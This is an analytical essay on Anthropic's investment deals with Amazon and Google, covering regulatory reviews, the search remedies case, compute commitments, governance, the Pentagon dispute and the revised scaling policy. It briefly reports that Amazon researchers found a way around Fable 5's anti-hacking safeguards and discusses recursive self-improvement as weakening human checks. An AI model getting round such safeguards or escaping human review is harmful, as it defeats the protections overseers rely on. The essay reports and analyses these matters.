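At least one provider had the right to consult or advise its partner, and at least one received advance notice of important decisions. The FTC did not say which, but the CMA's decisions show that both Amazon and Google had consultation rights at Anthropic. In at least one partnership, the developer could not release a new model through its own service before putting it on the investor's cloud, or keep a substantially better model for its own service. It's not clear whether these terms were Anthropic's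 or OpenAI's.

The developers also received discounts on compute, some much larger than certain publicly advertised discounts, along with engineering help and access to the providers' business customers.

### Three concerns and a split among the commissioners

Staff worried first about access to compute and skilled engineers. A cloud provider with a stake in one AI developer might give that developer's competitors less compute. In 2023, one provider wrote internally that it could not serve a growing number of startups that needed chips for short periods. Staff did not know whether this was still true, and it is stronger evidence of a shortage than of the partnerships causing one. Their main examples of the concern about engineers were deals with Inflection, Character.AI and Adept, not Anthropic or OpenAI.

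Their second concern was the difficulty of switching providers, and they had specific evidence about Anthropic. Besides its spending commitments, Anthropic used Amazon's Trainium chips, which customers can rent only through Amazon's cloud. The software for programming them works only with Amazon's chips, so a developer that leaves would have to rewrite part of its code as well as move its data. Such a move may also be slow. OpenAI agreed to move to Microsoft's cloud in July 2019, and changes to its public code suggest it was still moving 17 months later.

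The last concern was cloud providers' access to their partners' sensitive information. One provider could see its partner's customer numbers and weekly changes in revenue. One planned to train its own models on the output of its partner's models, and one described its partnership as a "bridge" until its own model was competitive. Staff did not name these providers, but the concern is relevant to Anthropic regardless because both Amazon and Google develop competing models. In an FTC blog post about the study, staff also asked how cloud providers might steer customers towards their own models over their partners', but left the question for future work.

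All five commissioners voted to publish the report, but they disagreed about how much it showed. In the FTC press release, Khan said it showed how such partnerships "can create lock-in", deprive startups of things they need and reveal sensitive information. Staff had been more cautious, writing that the partnerships "could" have these effects and that judging the effect on competition was beyond the scope of their work.

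Commissioner Andrew Ferguson, joined by Melissa Holyoak, objected to the section on the three concerns. Ferguson (2025) argued in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* that a quick study of three partnerships could not support broad conclusions, and that readers should skip the section or treat it with "tremendous skepticism". But Ferguson also wanted the FTC to make sure that large technology companies did not control AI developers in order to prevent competition. Holyoak (2025) nevertheless wrote in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* that the report left no doubt that Google, Amazon and Microsoft had significant roles in shaping AI markets. Holyoak suggested that later work might examine whether contracts between such companies restrict free speech.

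Ferguson's objection is a good reason not to cite the study as proof of harm. It is weaker against the findings about the contracts, which both dissenters considered worth publishing.

### Google's stake and the search case

Google's stake in Anthropic also came up in a case about internet search. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in search and search advertising. In November 2024 the Justice Department and a group of states proposed remedies, asking the court to bar Google from owning any interest in a search competitor or in an AI product that competes for users' queries. This would have forced Google to sell its Anthropic shares. The Justice Department and the states feared that Google would use AI to protect its position in search, but they did not claim that the investment in Anthropic was itself illegal.

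In February 2025, an AI company in which Google had invested, apparently Anthropic, told the court that forcing Google to sell its stake would lower the company's market value and make it harder to develop new products, Mintz (2025) reports. The company also argued that weakening it would help its much larger rivals, the opposite of what the government wanted. It had an obvious financial interest in opposing the sale, but a sudden sale of such a large stake could well have made it harder for the company to raise money.

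The government dropped the demand on 7 March 2025. The Justice Department's *Executive Summary of Plaintiffs' Revised Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) explained that evidence gathered for the case showed that the demand risked "unintended consequences in the evolving AI space". The department remained concerned that Google could use its money to influence AI companies, and asked instead for advance notice of new investments. The new proposal would therefore let Google keep its stake in Anthropic, as Bloomberg Law's *Google Can Keep Anthropic AI Investment Under Antitrust Plan* (2025) reported.

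Judge Mehta ruled on remedies on 2 September 2025 and did not order Google to sell anything, including its Chrome browser (Hughes Hubbard, 2025). Part of the ruling may help Anthropic compete, because it bars Google from using its distribution contracts for search, Chrome or Gemini to stop partners from also offering another company's AI product (text of the opinion in Picker, 2025, in *Antitrust*).

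No authority appears to have blocked or changed Anthropic's deals with Amazon and Google since then, although both companies have invested billions more.

The FTC is investigating Anthropic again, this time over possible unfair or deceptive conduct under consumer protection law. In October 2026 it demanded documents from Anthropic and OpenAI about security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy, and on 26 October it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives (Curi, 2026, *FTC demands Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). Anthropic has warned investors that the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to the design of its models.

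## Do the cloud deals push Anthropic into a commercial race?

The cloud deals give Anthropic good reasons to grow quickly, but so do its rivals, and the two pressures are hard to tell apart. Put together from several critics, the argument that the deals commit Anthropic to a race has five steps:

1. Research on the most advanced AI models needs enormous amounts of compute.
2. The compute comes from companies that want to sell as much of it as they can.
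3. Anthropic has promised these companies fixed payments for years, so its revenue must grow fast.
4. To keep growing, it must keep releasing models that match its rivals' models.
5. It therefore can't afford to slow down, even if it believes that safety requires it.

### Competition and safety are separate complaints

When the first deals were new, regulators worried about competition. Axios' *FTC chair Khan* (February 2024) reported that Lina Khan, then chair of the FTC, was looking for evidence that Microsoft, Google and Amazon demanded cloud spending, board seats or exclusivity in return for investing in AI startups. She saw AI as a chance to open up markets and disrupt "existing incumbents", but such terms could help the incumbents stay dominant.

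The safety complaint is that the money makes Anthropic develop and release powerful models faster than it should. Remedies meant to increase competition could make this problem worse. A regulator concerned about competition wants many independent AI developers competing for customers, but the more rivals a developer has, the less time it can spend on safety. Anthropic could therefore still be in a commercial race even if it cut all ties to Amazon and Google.

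In *Policy Experts Discuss What Anthropic’s IPO Means for the Economy* (2026), the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, asked four experts which single change would do most to make Anthropic accountable. It gave Senator Bernie Sanders’s idea of public ownership stakes as one possibility. A second panel in December, *Policy Experts Discuss Anthropic and the Generative-AI Economy’s Financing Web* (2026), discussed circular financing, and the institute warned there that an end to the AI boom would also hurt people who own no AI shares. A downturn would matter for safety too, because Anthropic would be most tempted to cut corners when money was short.

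### Does a safety-focused lab need this much compute?

Anthropic replies to the first step that a company has to build frontier models, the most capable available, to have much influence on safety. Dubach explains this reasoning in *Two Anthropics*. A lab at the frontier can hire the best safety researchers and speak with authority to policymakers, and its rivals may copy safety practices they see working. In its IPO filing, Anthropic calls frontier capability and safety "mutually reinforcing", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*.

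But rivals respond to Anthropic's products as well as its safety practices, so a better Claude gives OpenAI and Google a reason to speed up. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Mowshowitz credits the company with taking bold stands at substantial cost, but says that its very good models are "not entirely a good thing".

A lab without cloud companies as investors could still do useful safety work by experimenting on smaller models or testing other companies' models, as the independent evaluator METR does. But it would have no say in how those companies train their models or when they release them.

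Such a lab could also try to build frontier models with money from other investors and rent compute as an ordinary customer. That would have been hard in 2023, when Anthropic's Series C round raised $450 million, about a ninth of what Amazon promised four months later. It looks more feasible now, since about 71% of the money Anthropic raised before its IPO came from investors other than Amazon and Google, although those investors included Microsoft and Nvidia. The lab would avoid having a shareholder that also sells a competing model. It would still owe large compute bills, probably to the same few suppliers, and its financial investors would also want growth.

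Anthropic's defenders answer the second step by pointing to its several competing suppliers and to the limits on what its investors receive. The Information, writing while Khan's FTC was studying the partnerships, argued that Anthropic had "a lot more independence" from its shareholders than OpenAI. Microsoft had access to the weights of OpenAI's GPT-4 (the numbers that make up the trained model) and could have used them to recreate much of OpenAI's software. Two people familiar with Anthropic's agreements said that Amazon and Google did not get its weights. If that is still true, neither company could keep using a Claude model that Anthropic had withdrawn.

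### Do the bills force Anthropic to grow?

A minimum-spend commitment puts pressure on Anthropic by requiring it to find the money for chips, not by dictating what it does with them. Amazon earns the same amount whether Anthropic uses its Trainium chips to train a larger model or to study the safety of an old one.

*The biggest surprises in Anthropic's IPO* (Fried, 2026) describes a mismatch between what Anthropic owes and what it can count on receiving. Its compute contracts run for years, while many of its customers pay by usage and make no long-term commitment. Its five largest customers provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, so losing even one would hurt. Circular financing worsens the mismatch because investors' cash lets Anthropic sign larger contracts than its sales alone would support, and later sales have to make up the difference.

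The revenue targets attached to Google's money reward growth directly, but they probably mattered more in April 2026 than they do now. At the IPO, Google still had at most $20 billion on offer, which is small next to the roughly $249 billion Anthropic held afterwards.

Anthropic's third-quarter results provide some evidence for the fourth step. Revenue grew by 45% in three months, which Mowshowitz considers slow by Anthropic's standards. He attributes part of the slowdown to a period when Claude compared less well with rival models, though he also mentions seasonal effects and problems with data retention in Fable, one of the Claude models. So weaker models probably did slow Anthropic's growth somewhat. But revenue still rose quickly, so Anthropic is not yet struggling to pay its suppliers.

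Anthropic's own filing goes further than its critics do. Mowshowitz reads it as saying that the core of the business plan is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without it. Many safety researchers consider this one of the most dangerous stages of AI development, because humans may no longer be able to check each step. Anthropic says it is pursuing this because of competition from other labs, which it would face whoever owned its shares.

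### Could Anthropic afford to slow down?

If Anthropic held back its next model for a year and its annual revenue fell by half, from $68 billion to $34 billion, it would owe its suppliers $69.8 billion over that year. That is about $36 billion more than its revenue, and it would also have salaries and other costs. The $249 billion it had after the IPO could cover the shortfall. Halving revenue is a harsh assumption, since its existing models would stay on sale.

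That cash could not cover a halt of many years, because Anthropic's total commitments are more than three times as large and customers would leave as its models aged. So the fifth step of the argument is plausible for a long pause but not for a delay of a few months.

Anthropic might not choose a delay even though it could afford one. People who bought shares in the IPO were paying for future growth, and a delay would probably lower the share price. In *Anthropic’s Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure* (2026), a podcast from the legal publication Lawfare, Kevin Frazier and Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School discuss what would make a safety commitment last when it conflicts sharply with profit. Mowshowitz thinks the filing gives investors little warning of such a conflict. He says Anthropic is downplaying both the danger from AI and its own willingness "to pay real costs for safety"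 in order to sound like a normal company.

### Can the Long-Term Benefit Trust resist investors?

Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that being a public benefit corporation does not make the company's directors directly accountable to anyone except stockholders. Anthropic set up the Trust to widen that accountability.

*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* (Stein-Perlman, 2024) questioned this on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site popular with people who work on AI risk. Stein-Perlman wrote that Anthropic mostly cited the Trust as a reason to believe it could put safety above profit, but had not published the details. People who helped design the Trust had already described one weakness in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. A large enough majority of stockholders can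 change the Trust's rules without the trustees' agreement. The designers called this "a kind of failsafe" that protects stockholders, and said the required majority would grow over time.

Amazon and Google can make little use of this weakness because they have no votes. It matters more for the founders and employees. Mowshowitz expects the founders to run the company indefinitely and sees the Trust as "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". If the founders came to believe that Anthropic had to move faster to survive, the trustees could object and use their board majority, but they might be overruled.

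### The Pentagon's terms

Anthropic's clearest refusal of a customer came in February 2026. The Pentagon wanted AI companies with defence contracts to allow all lawful uses of their models, but Anthropic insisted on exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and for autonomous weapons. On 26 February Dario Amodei said the company "cannot in good conscience accede" to the Pentagon's demands (Toropin and O'Brien, 2026, *Dario Amodei says he ‘cannot in good conscience’ bow to Pentagon’s demands*).

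The contract was worth about $200 million, roughly 1% of Anthropic's annual revenue, according to Mathews (2026) in *Anthropic's investors could be the key to ending its Pentagon standoff*. The bigger danger was that the Pentagon would declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which could stop military contractors from using Claude. Business customers supplied about 80% of Anthropic's revenue, according to Reuters' *Big tech group supports Anthropic in Pentagon fight* (2026). The Pentagon went ahead with the designation. A US appeals court upheld it in September, and Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, The Next Web reported in October 2026. The refusal also brought Anthropic some new business, as Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's store within days.

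Many of Anthropic's investors wanted a settlement. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, discussed the dispute with Amodei, and the venture capital firms Lightspeed and Iconiq contacted Anthropic's executives. Some investors told Reuters that Amodei had antagonised officials instead of winning them over. Others thought he could no longer give way without alienating employees and customers. The six investors Mathews interviewed were also divided. One said Amodei had done the right thing even if it cost the company money.

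Amazon gave little public support. Jassy declined to take Anthropic's side when he met Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, according to *Anthropic's investors don't have its back in its fight with the Pentagon* (Albergotti, 2026). His refusal may not have been hostile, since another investor said Anthropic had asked its backers to keep quiet. An industry group whose members include Amazon and Nvidia also wrote to express concern about the proposed designation, without naming Anthropic.

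None of these reports describes Amazon or Google asking Anthropic to accept the Pentagon's terms. Anthropic's refusal is good evidence that it can hold a position that worries its investors and puts sales at risk. It is weaker evidence about racing, because the dispute was about how the military could use Claude, not how quickly Anthropic should build the next version.

Anthropic has not retreated since. In its IPO filing, it warns of "political backlash" over its safety positions, according to *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026). *Anthropic Warns of Trump Backlash in IPO Filing* (Political Wire, 2026) quotes Axios as saying the company has no plans to change its behaviour.

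### When Amazon did affect a release

In June 2026 Amazon's influence led to a restriction on what Anthropic could sell. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June with safeguards against its use for hacking. According to *The week that changed AI* (Nolan, 2026), Amazon researchers found a way around them and told Anthropic. Two days after the release, Jassy mentioned the flaw to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did so the same day.

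The next day the government told Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the models, and the Commerce Department gave it 90 minutes. Export controls then barred foreign nationals, including those living in the United States, from using the models. Anthropic took this as an effective ban and pulled its most powerful models from the market. Fable has since gone back on sale.

Of these cases, this is the only one where an investor's action clearly changed which models Anthropic offered, and it is evidence against the racing argument. Jassy also told Bessent that the hacking abilities of other labs' models were a concern. Still, the episode shows that Amazon can greatly affect Anthropic without a vote, because it tests Claude closely and its chief executive talks to senior officials.

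### The dropped promise to pause

Anthropic loosened its main safety policy on 24 February 2026, two days before Amodei refused the Pentagon's terms. The Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, set out levels of AI capability and the safeguards each would require. Anthropic had promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put the safeguards in place before a model reached the next level, but it dropped that promise in version 3.0.

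In its place, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a roadmap of safety goals, regular risk reports with provisions for outside review, and recommendations for the whole industry. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a newsletter article, notes that Anthropic describes the roadmap's goals as nonbinding. Anthropic's list of versions shows that the company had revised the policy three more times by the end of May.

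Anthropic cited its competitors as the reason. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said "it wouldn’t actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models" while competitors were "blazing ahead", Futurism reported. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the policy's argument that if one developer paused alone, the least careful companies would set the field's pace and the careful ones could no longer do useful safety research. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* identifies this as the main justification and calls it a collective action problem, since the risk depends on what every frontier developer does.

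Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, gave a personal defence in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Karnofsky wrote that earlier versions of the policy had always said Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones, although readers could easily have thought the promise was binding. This answers the charge that Anthropic broke its word, but it also means the promise was weakest when rivals were pressing ahead, which is when it would have mattered most.

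The case for commercial pressure rests largely on timing. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* points out that Anthropic raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion in the same month as the change. A promise to stop training could have worried those investors. But none of these accounts traces the change to Amazon or Google, whose larger investments came two months later. Competition in general is the better-supported explanation, and it pushed Anthropic in the same direction as its investors' interests.

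### Slowing down together

In September 2026 Amodei called for the industry to slow the development of the most advanced models. Anthropic filed for its IPO only weeks later, according to PBS News' *Anthropic files for potentially the biggest IPO ever* (2026). The company did not delay the listing. Primack's *Anthropic IPO won't be slowed by safety uproar* (2026) had cited sources who said it was still likely to go public that year.

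Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, gave more detail on the proposed law. It would require risk assessments and outside testing, and would let the government block risky training. It would also make a lab wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. Anthropic could easily withstand a wait of that length, and its rivals would have to wait too.

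According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic says in its IPO filing that it will let independent evaluators work inside the company whatever others do, but that the other slowdown measures must apply across the industry. Anthropic's influence on the law may also serve its own interests. Mowshowitz judged Anthropic's leaked draft of an AI bill "not clearly superior to passing nothing", because it would have overridden so much state law.

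Amodei's proposals are mild evidence of independence from the cloud companies, because those companies might sell less compute if every lab trained its models more slowly. Anthropic's refusal to slow down unilaterally is mild evidence of commercial pressure, but again no source connects it to Amazon or Google. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the head of Google DeepMind has also suggested that no single company can slow down without government action. Google DeepMind's parent company has its own cloud, and the lab owes no outside provider a minimum payment, so a lab can evidently reach this position without contracts like Anthropic's.
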